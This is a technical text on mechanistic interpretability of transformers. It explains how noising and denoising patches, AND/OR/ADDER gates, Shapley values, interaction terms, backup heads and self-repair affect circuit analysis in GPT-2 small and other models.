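An exact patch avoids the errors that saturation, curvature in later layers and double counting in products cause in the linear approximation. It also avoids the failure that GradDrop addresses, since cancelling effects cause errors only when the approximation misestimates one of them.

Exact single scores can still give the wrong answer about a group. For components 1 and 2 patched together, the expansion to second order is

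$$\Delta_{12} \approx \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \delta_1^{\top} H_{12}\, \delta_2$$

where $H_{12}$ contains the second derivatives that involve one coordinate from each component. The last term appears in neither single score, however accurately the analyst measures them. GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of heads and MLP blocks, each with its own term. The two positions that share attention in the GIM example and the redundant heads in the sorting models are both cases where such joint effects matter.

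Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that pruning heads by a gradient score preserved performance better than pruning them by the exact effect of removing each head alone. Interactions between heads could explain this, but so could noise, because only 8 of the 96 heads they tested in the translation model's encoder had a statistically significant effect when removed individually.

Hanna and colleagues built circuits from both exact and estimated edge scores. On the indirect object task, with logit difference as the measure, the exact scores gave much more faithful circuits than the estimates did. On a task where the model names a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and neither set of exact scores did as well. Hanna and colleagues suspect that this circuit may have scored high by leaving out heads that work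 against the right answer.

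## When components interact: why single scores do not add up

Suppose a model's answer depends on only two components, A and B. Each has a clean output, written as 1, and a corrupted output, written as 0. The output measure is 1 when both components are clean and 0 when both are corrupted. When only one is clean, the measure depends on how later layers combine the two outputs. It is 0 if they compute A AND B, 1 if they compute A OR B, and 0.5 if they add the outputs with equal weight.

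The last two columns of the table show how far the output falls when the analyst noises A and leaves B clean, and how far it rises when the analyst denoises A and leaves B corrupted.

| Output | Both clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Neither clean | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½A + ½B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

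B gets the same scores as A. The noising scores therefore add up to 2 in the AND case and 0 in the OR case, although corrupting both components together lowers the output by 1 in both cases. The sum matches the joint effect only in the third case. These scores are exact, so better estimates would not remove the mismatch.

Heimersheim and Nanda used the AND and OR cases to explain why noising and denoising can disagree. AND resembles components in series, where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR resembles components in parallel, such as a head and its backup. In a circuit they invented, a previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Noising shows that the model needs both the head and the neuron, but denoising detects only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean output is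 enough because it already reflects both words, while restoring only the head leaves "Peace" corrupted.

### Which gates each experiment finds

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these combinations gates, and call the additive one an ADDER. A gate consists of a receiving component and the components that send it input. Ordinary transformer parts can produce all three gates. In their toy model, two heads each write 1 into a one-dimensional residual stream when active, and a neuron reads the sum $x$. If the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, it outputs 1 only when both heads are active. If it computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, it outputs 1 when at least one head is active. If it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, it outputs the sum itself, which makes the gate an ADDER.

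Noising recovers every edge of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate, because the remaining sender keeps the gate on. Denoising recovers every edge of an OR or ADDER gate but not of an AND gate.

The search procedure also affects which edges are found. Edge attribution patching scores each edge with all the others intact, so with noising it finds neither edge of a two-way OR gate. ACDC, the greedy search based on exact patching, removes each edge that tests as unimportant before testing the next. Once it has removed one edge of an OR gate, the other becomes essential and stays in the circuit, so the order of the search determines which one is kept. Edge Pruning, which learns an on-off mask over all edges at once, also kept one of the two in the toy model, and which one it kept depended on the mask's starting values.

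Most automatic searches use noising, so they tend to miss part of any OR gate. This leaves the circuit incomplete, though no less faithful. Chen and colleagues therefore run each search with both noising and denoising and compare the circuits. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

They checked these labels on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The OR gates mostly joined heads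 with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are similar in size. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits equal in size, after a check on a 100-edge circuit suggested this worked acceptably. Removing a combined circuit from the model harmed task performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which supports the claim that noising misses important edges. But the combined circuits were usually no more faithful, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mostly theoretical.

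### Shapley values

With two conflicting scores, an analyst might simply average them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members, is a systematic way to do this. Start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time in some order. A component's contribution is the change in output when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

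$$\phi_c = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,Y(S_{\pi,c}\cup\{c\}) - Y(S_{\pi,c})\,\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $S_{\pi,c}$ is the set of components restored before $c$ in order $\pi$, and $Y(S)$ is the output when only the components in $S$ are clean.

A's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders of adding the two components. A contributes its denoising score when it is added first and its noising score when it is added second. The average is (0 + 1)/2 for AND, (1 + 0)/2 for OR and (0.5 + 0.5)/2 for the sum, which is one half in all three cases.

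Shapley values always add up to the total effect because they divide each interaction equally among the components that take part in it. In the AND case, neither component has an effect alone, so each gets half of the joint effect of 1. In the OR case, each component has an effect of 1 alone, but their joint effect is also only 1, so half of the excess is subtracted from each and both again score 1/2. An analyst who sees only the scores can't tell the two cases apart.

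That loss matters less when the aim is to shrink or improve a model. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) estimated Shapley values for the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model, on a task where it judges whether one sentence implies another. For each of 15 languages, they removed the four to nine heads with clearly negative values. Accuracy rose in every language, by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points. To save computation, they stopped removing heads in each random ordering once fewer than half remained. Their values therefore mostly describe what a head does in a largely intact model, so they are closer to noising scores than true Shapley values would be.

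Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. They ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic, then tested the model on school maths problems with some of them removed. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking separates important experts from unimportant ones, but low-ranked experts can still matter when removed together.

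Exact values take little compute when there are few units. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, divides a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. Each input can be clean or corrupted, so there are only eight combinations to run.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extended Shapley values from single items to groups up to a chosen size. With groups of up to two, the pair gets its own score, which distinguishes the gates: A, B and the pair receive 0, 0 and 1 for AND; 1, 1 and −1 for OR; and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the sum.

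### Noising equals denoising plus interaction

We can write a similar term for one component and the rest of the model. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output when both are clean, $Y_{10}$ the output when only the component is clean, $Y_{01}$ the output when only the rest is clean, and $Y_{00}$ the output when neither is. The noising effect $N$, the denoising effect $D$ and the interaction $I$ are

$$N = Y_{11} - Y_{01}, \qquad D = Y_{10} - Y_{00}, \qquad I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

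and it follows that

$$N = D + I$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation for transformers from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For the three gates, $I$ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the sum.

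The same calculation works on a logit difference. In the earlier noising and denoising example, corrupting the head lowered the logit difference by 2.4 and restoring it raised the logit difference by 1.2, so the interaction is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. The full difference of 6 between the two prompts consists of 1.2 from restoring the head alone, 3.6 from restoring the rest alone, and 1.2 that appears only when both are clean.

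Every component in a transformer has a "rest" that can interact with it in this way, because the residual stream and the other heads in the layer carry information past it. Patching one head leaves this bypass unchanged, so the bypass stays clean in a noising experiment and corrupted in a denoising one. Later layers receive the sum of the head's output and the bypass.

If the later layers were affine, meaning linear apart from a constant, changing the head's output would have the same effect whatever the bypass carried, and the interaction would be zero. Attention, MLP blocks and layer normalisation all depart from this. For a smooth function of the stream, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

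$$I = \delta_c^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_r$$

where $\delta_c$ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, $\delta_r$ is the same difference for the bypass, and $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the states between the four runs. For example, suppose the later layers square their input, the component goes from 0 to 1, and the bypass goes from 0 to 2. The four outputs are $Y_{11}$ = 9, $Y_{10}$ = 1, $Y_{01}$ = 4 and $Y_{00}$ = 0, so the interaction is 4. The formula gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, since the second derivative of a square is 2. The formula is exact, unlike the second-order correction to attribution patching.

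It also implies that interaction should be small when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of GPT-2 small's heads, once by noising and once by denoising, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
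| Indirect object | the two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | the start year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the indirect object task with three unrelated names, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task. In such cases, which heads count as "most important" depends largely on which way the analyst patched.

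Artificial benchmarks can fail to reveal this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components mostly add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method can succeed on these models without handling the kind of interactions found in GPT-2.

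The output measure can also create an interaction. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a logit difference that is otherwise 0. They don't interact on that scale. But the probability of the right name against the wrong one is 0.50 with neither head, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. Noising one head lowers this probability by 0.10 and denoising one raises it by 0.38, so the interaction is −0.28. The pair looks partly redundant only because probability levels off near 1.

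### Heads that matter mainly through interaction

The detailed results for the indirect object task come from 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the corrupted prompt used the same template with three unrelated names. The table shows average effects on the logit difference and each head's rank among all 144 heads.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
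|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
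| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |

L9H9 has a large denoising effect because its clean output directly raises the logit of "Mary" in a run where nothing else favours that name. Corrupting it in the clean run reduces performance by only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. Corrupting L9H6 improves the answer slightly on average, so a signed noising ranking places it third from the bottom, even though it is one of the three name movers.

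The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern, with small denoising effects, most of them close to zero. These heads signal a repeated name, but neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the corrupted prompt, so the signal is of no use to later heads there. In the clean run, it strongly affects which of the two names the name movers select. All nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only L5H5 does by denoising effect.

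Averaging the two scores would again hide the difference between the name mover L10H0 and the S-inhibition head L8H6. Both average about 0.60, but L10H0 contributes more on its own, while L8H6 contributes only alongside other heads.

These patterns are averages over prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its mean. A head's position also limits its interaction term. For example, L11H10 is in the last layer, so there is little nonlinear computation after it through which it could interact with the bypass.

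### From single components to groups

Circuit studies usually ablate sets of components, and then the members of the set interact with one another as well as with the rest of the model. Let $N(C)$ be the loss from noising every component in a set $C$ at once. It expands into

$$N(C) = \sum_{c \in C} N(c) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C\\ |T| \ge 2}} X(T)$$

where $X(T)$ is the cross-component interaction of the subset $T$. For a pair, it is the joint loss minus the two single losses:

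$$X(A,B) = N(A,B) - N(A) - N(B)$$

For three components, the interaction term is what remains of their joint loss after subtracting the single losses and the pair terms, and larger groups follow the same pattern. Higher terms can matter even when all the lower ones are zero. If any one of three components is enough for the right answer, noising one or two of them has no effect. All the single losses and pair terms are then 0 and the triple term is 1, so an analyst who tested every pair but no triples would miss all three components.

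The pair term is easy to misread, because for the same gate its sign is opposite to that of the single-component interaction $I$.

| | AND | OR | Equal sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction of A with the rest, $I(A)$ | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Joint effect minus single effects, noising | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Joint effect minus single effects, denoising | +1 | −1 | 0 |

$I(A)$ measures how much A matters when B is clean, while $X(A,B)$ measures how much more A matters once B is corrupted. In noising experiments, corrupting redundant components together does more damage than the sum of their single scores, and in denoising experiments, restoring them together recovers less than the sum of their single scores.

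In *Gotta Catch them all*, a 2026 study of sycophancy in a language model, ablating six important heads together had only 17% to 24% of the summed effect of ablating them singly. The study attributes this to the heads compensating for each other, but compensation should make the single effects small and the joint effect large. A joint effect far below the sum better fits heads that depend on each other or whose ablations partly cancel. In the same study, ablating a group of ten heads together had 1.27 to 1.48 times their summed effect on two kinds of sycophancy. This might not show dependence, because the measure was KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. Two independent heads that shift the logits equally in the same direction would have about twice their summed effect.

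In the indirect object circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured $X$ for each of the 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head with one duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. All 36 values were negative, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on signals from the earlier heads. The largest in magnitude was −0.503, for L8H6 and L5H5. Noising these two heads separately causes losses of 1.214 and 1.082, which add up to 2.296. Noising them together causes a loss of only about 1.79, because L8H6 has less to pass on once L5H5 is corrupted.

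MLP blocks also interact. In the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the average logit of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. Ablating MLP block 1 lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each block seems to partly compensate for the loss of the other, although the original study of this circuit described the early blocks mostly as a chain. Block 0 did behave like part of a chain. Ablating it together with any one of the next three blocks lowered the difference by 0.286 to 0.391 less than the sum of their separate effects.

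A positive $X$ doesn't always mean redundancy. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have positive terms, but these heads don't do the same job. Corrupting the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves the effect of the negative name mover L10H7, from −1.25 to −0.62. Without the S-inhibition signal, L10H7 presumably attends less to "Mary" and so lowers that name's logit less. Neither AND nor OR describes this relationship well.

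Groups with opposite effects need separate treatment for a similar reason. Suppose two redundant heads support the answer, with a pair term of +1, and two redundant heads oppose it, with a pair term of −1. The interactions among all four heads then add up to zero. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore computes interaction separately for the components that tie a model's answer to the image and for those that push it to report objects that aren't there.

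### Ablating all heads does less damage than ablating the circuit

Ablating more components can do less damage. On the same 1,000 pairs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their outputs on the corrupted prompt, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they replaced only the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit, it fell by 4.75. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit.

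To see why, treat the circuit as one group and the other 118 heads as another:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| Sum of the two | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit is already ablated, so the interaction between the groups is about −2.5. These heads shift the output towards the correct name when the circuit is working and towards the wrong name when it isn't.

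GPT-2 small's usual logit difference on this task is about 3.6. A fall of 3.68 brings the difference close to zero, but a fall of 4.75 gives "John" the higher logit. Removing the circuit therefore takes away the model's ability to do the task and also leaves the remaining heads running on a clean prompt without the heads that normally counterbalance them.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar result for edges. On both the indirect object and greater-than tasks, knocking out all the edges in the model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit's edges. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's ability the circuit contains.

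### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Noising scores include an interaction term. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against looking for a score without one, and their results show the drawbacks of each way of removing it.

Denoising scores exclude the interaction term, but ranking by them drops eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads from the top 26, even though the name movers couldn't choose correctly without these heads. Closely matched prompts make the term small, but when the prompts differ only in that the two names swap roles, all four of the circuit's induction heads drop out of the noising top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the names are unrelated. The noising and denoising rankings then agree partly because both miss the same heads. Combining heads into larger units doesn't remove the problem either, because the circuit as a whole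 still interacts with the other 118 heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic, by measuring each component in both directions and reporting the difference. A large negative value suggests that the rest of the model can work without the component, and a large positive value suggests that the component depends on something else being present. This takes about twice as many runs as noising alone, which is practical for heads and MLP blocks in a small model. Publishing a ranking from one direction without this check would be hard to justify when the prompts differ as much as they do in the indirect object task.

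A small interaction is weaker evidence. L11H2, a backup name mover, has an interaction of only 0.002. Yet its noising effect changes from −0.36 in the intact model, where it works against the right answer, to +0.24 once the three name movers are corrupted. The single-component term does not capture this change because it uses only L11H2's outputs from the ordinary clean and corrupted runs. When the name movers are corrupted in a clean run, L11H2 receives a different input and produces a new output.

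The interaction term can also be negative when there is little redundancy. Three other backup heads (L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10) have negative interactions, as a backup should, but their effects barely change when the name movers are corrupted. The analyst has to ablate groups of heads to find out which heads respond to the loss of which others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backup heads this way.

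### The cost of exact accounting

Calculating an interaction term requires the model's output for every subset of the group it describes. A pair needs four runs per prompt, three components need eight, and $n$ components need $2^n$. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, which an analyst could test with enough effort. But they have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets in total, and even the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have 67 million. Exact Shapley values require the same number of runs, since they average over all these subsets.

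In small groups of components, it is possible to test every subset. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) covers all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the indirect object circuit, and gives each pair separate scores for redundancy and synergy (the part of an effect that needs both members). A single signed number can't separate the two. If two heads formed an AND gate on half of the prompts and an OR gate on the other half, their average interaction would be zero, the same as for two independent heads. The strongest redundancy was between duplicate-token and induction heads, which scored 0.226 for redundancy and 0 for synergy. Pairs of S-inhibition heads scored 0.200 for synergy and 0.039 for redundancy. L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

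For larger groups, researchers have to assume that most interactions are negligible. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) ablates random subsets, trains a set of decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the main interactions from them. Random subsets can reveal redundancy that single and paired ablations miss. For example, if each head has a 50% chance of being removed, three redundant heads will all be missing from about one subset in eight.

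Butler and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice history questions, working with three layers (96 heads) at a time. They used the predictions to decide which heads to remove, and compared the results with those from a scoring method that gives each head one additive score. With the same number of heads remaining, accuracy was higher when the choice of heads allowed for interactions, in early, middle and late layers. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, also accounted for more of the predicted variation in later layers.

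The method assumes that when many heads interact strongly, smaller groups of those heads also interact detectably. Butler and colleagues found this pattern when they masked words and image patches in a model's input, and in their simulations the decision trees did worse without it. Better pruning suggests that the assumption is useful for attention heads too, but it doesn't establish that the method finds every important group of heads.

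## Self-repair and backup heads: importance that appears only after damage

Some interactions arise because later components change their output when an earlier one is missing. This is called self-repair if the change makes up for the loss. Self-repair can make an important head look dispensable under ablation, and it can make the model's answer depend on a head that had almost no effect in the intact model.

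### How the backup heads came to light

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while checking their own circuit. Most kinds of head in the circuit come in several copies, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check for others they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 from a baseline of 3.56. When they repeated path patching to the logits with the name movers still ablated, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers also worked against the right answer less, and one of them, L10H7, began to support it.

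Wang and colleagues selected eight heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect of more than 2% after the knockout, a choice they call arbitrary. These heads are grouped by their response to this one experiment, and they behave differently in the intact model. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 attend to names and copy them much as the name movers do. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 attends more to the first "John", and L9H7 attends to the second.

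*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the knockout in 2026 and found a somewhat larger loss, from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. The setups differ too much for this to contradict the original result. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and mean ablation. The 2026 experiment used one template, with 96 prompts in each of four samples, and zero ablation. It also measured how much each group of heads added directly to the logit difference:

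| | Intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The embedding and MLP blocks contribute the small remainder. The eight named backup heads gained 1.11, and the other 133 heads, including the two negative name movers, gained 1.17. The named backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation from heads.

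Ablating only the eight backups lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about as much as ablating only the three name movers. The drops from ablating each of the eleven heads individually add up to 0.67, but ablating them all together produced a drop of 1.30. The logit difference was still about 1.27 afterwards, so the model has other ways of favouring the right name.

### Self-repair in other models

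Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between a head's direct effect and its total effect:

$$\text{self-repair}(c) = \text{DE}(c) - \text{TE}(c)$$

If the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed, this is the indirect effect with its sign reversed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They then measured how this changed each later layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top choice. When they replaced the attention output in layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more, while the contributions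 of other attention layers hardly changed. The paper names the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Many late MLP blocks lower the logit of the model's top choice, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation they lowered it less, which contributed to the repair. At middle layers, the changes in attention and MLP blocks together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP blocks' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it. At that layer, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, which measures how predictable the repair was, not how complete.

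A component can have no total effect for two reasons. Suppose a component writes $x$ and later components add $f$, so the output is $x + f$. Under complete erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is 0 with or without the component. Under complete self-repair, $f$ is 0 when the component is working and equals the component's usual output when it is missing. Ablation gives a score of 0 in both cases, but the component normally produces the answer only in the second.

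McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt, while Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but ablating them usually still caused a small loss. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and later components sometimes overcompensated, so that ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

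### Heads that suppress less and heads that copy more

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why negative name movers contribute to repair. On ordinary text, head L10H7 mostly responds when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. It attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output distribution.

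On the indirect object task, the name movers promote "Mary", and the two negative name movers respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit. If the name movers are missing, there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$) they ablated the name movers, and defined the head's share of the repair as

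$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. They were already active before the damage, and they repair it by doing less of what they did before.

Backup heads respond in the opposite direction. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, and when the name movers are removed, they attend to it more and raise its logit. To find out what the backup heads respond to, McDougall and colleagues edited the name movers' output to remove the direction that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Most backup heads behaved much as before, so some other part of that output must control them. The study didn't identify which part.

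### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Repair can occur even when no later head or MLP block changes. In some Pythia models, the heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads could still show self-repair.

The cause is the normalisation's divisor, which is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector once its mean has been subtracted. A head that strongly supports the right token often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the vector. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that remains. With $s$ as the divisor before the ablation and $s'$ as the divisor after it, the logit changes by

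$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{s}{s'}\,\text{DE}(c)$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15 above the vocabulary average, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that $s/s' = 1.02$. The logit relative to the average then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

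Rushing and Nanda measured how often the LayerNorm divisor shrinks after ablating L11H2 in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where this head had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because the ratio is erratic on single tokens and they had to clip it to between 0 and 100%.

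The boost is proportional to the quantity measured, so the same 2% rescaling would add only about 0.05 to a logit difference of 2.57. Normalisation therefore probably explains little of the repair on the indirect object task. Analysts can remove its effect by fixing the divisor at its value from the unablated run.

Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated L10H11, a head just before the last MLP block, and identified the neuron that repaired the most on each token. That neuron had typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 in the last block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied across prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of tokens.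 Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that partly cancelled.

| Source of repair | Setting | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Later attention layers and MLP blocks | whole attention layers, factual prompts, Chinchilla 7B | about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers |
| Negative name movers | name movers, indirect object task, GPT-2 small | 39% of the repair by later heads |
| Normalisation | single heads, ordinary text, several models | about 30% of the head's direct effect |
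| Erasure neurons | single heads, ordinary text, several models | no overall estimate |

These percentages have different denominators and come from different models, so they don't add up to a full account of any one case.

### Is dropout the cause?

Dropout switches off random activations during training so that a model can't rely too heavily on any of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and Wang and colleagues suggested that this taught the model to cope with missing parts.

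Self-repair occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes self-repair. That is right for self-repair in general, but dropout could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, but Pythia differs from GPT-2 in using separate embedding and unembedding matrices as well. A clear answer would require two models that differ only in dropout.

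Newer evidence suggests that some repair is a by-product of ordinary computation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity between the two outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The pattern was absent early in training and then strengthened as it continued.

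Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of a layer's output the next layer received. When they doubled the amount, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against the earlier layer's. When they removed it, the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing output, as self-repair would, most clearly in early layers. They caution that such a large change takes the model outside its normal states, and that the compensation may have a separate cause.

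The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models, so correction between neighbouring layers can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link the absence to dropout in these models' architectures, which would mean that dropout discourages this kind of correction.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more general hypothesis, which they call iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer and each layer refines it. Several heads can do the same job, and the first one to do it also signals that the job is done. If that head is missing, the job is still undone, so a later head does it. In support, they found that backup name movers also move names on ordinary text, and that they do so on the indirect object task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Previous-token and induction heads don't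 seem to have backups of this kind, which is evidence against the hypothesis, though Rushing and Nanda describe that observation as anecdotal.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training updates occasionally break components, so robustness to damage is useful during training even though nothing breaks afterwards. They had no direct evidence for this.

### Searching for backups with conditional co-ablation

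Finding backups by hand requires the analyst to ablate the right group first and then notice what changes. Conditional co-ablation automates the second part. The analyst supplies a primary set $P$, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the method scores each of the other 141 heads:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits, $z_0$.
2. Ablate each of the 141 heads alone and measure how far the logits move from $z_0$.
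3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the new logits, $z_P$.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads in turn and measure how far the logits move from $z_P$.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

In symbols, the score of head $u$ is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_P - z_{P \cup u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i q_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big]$$

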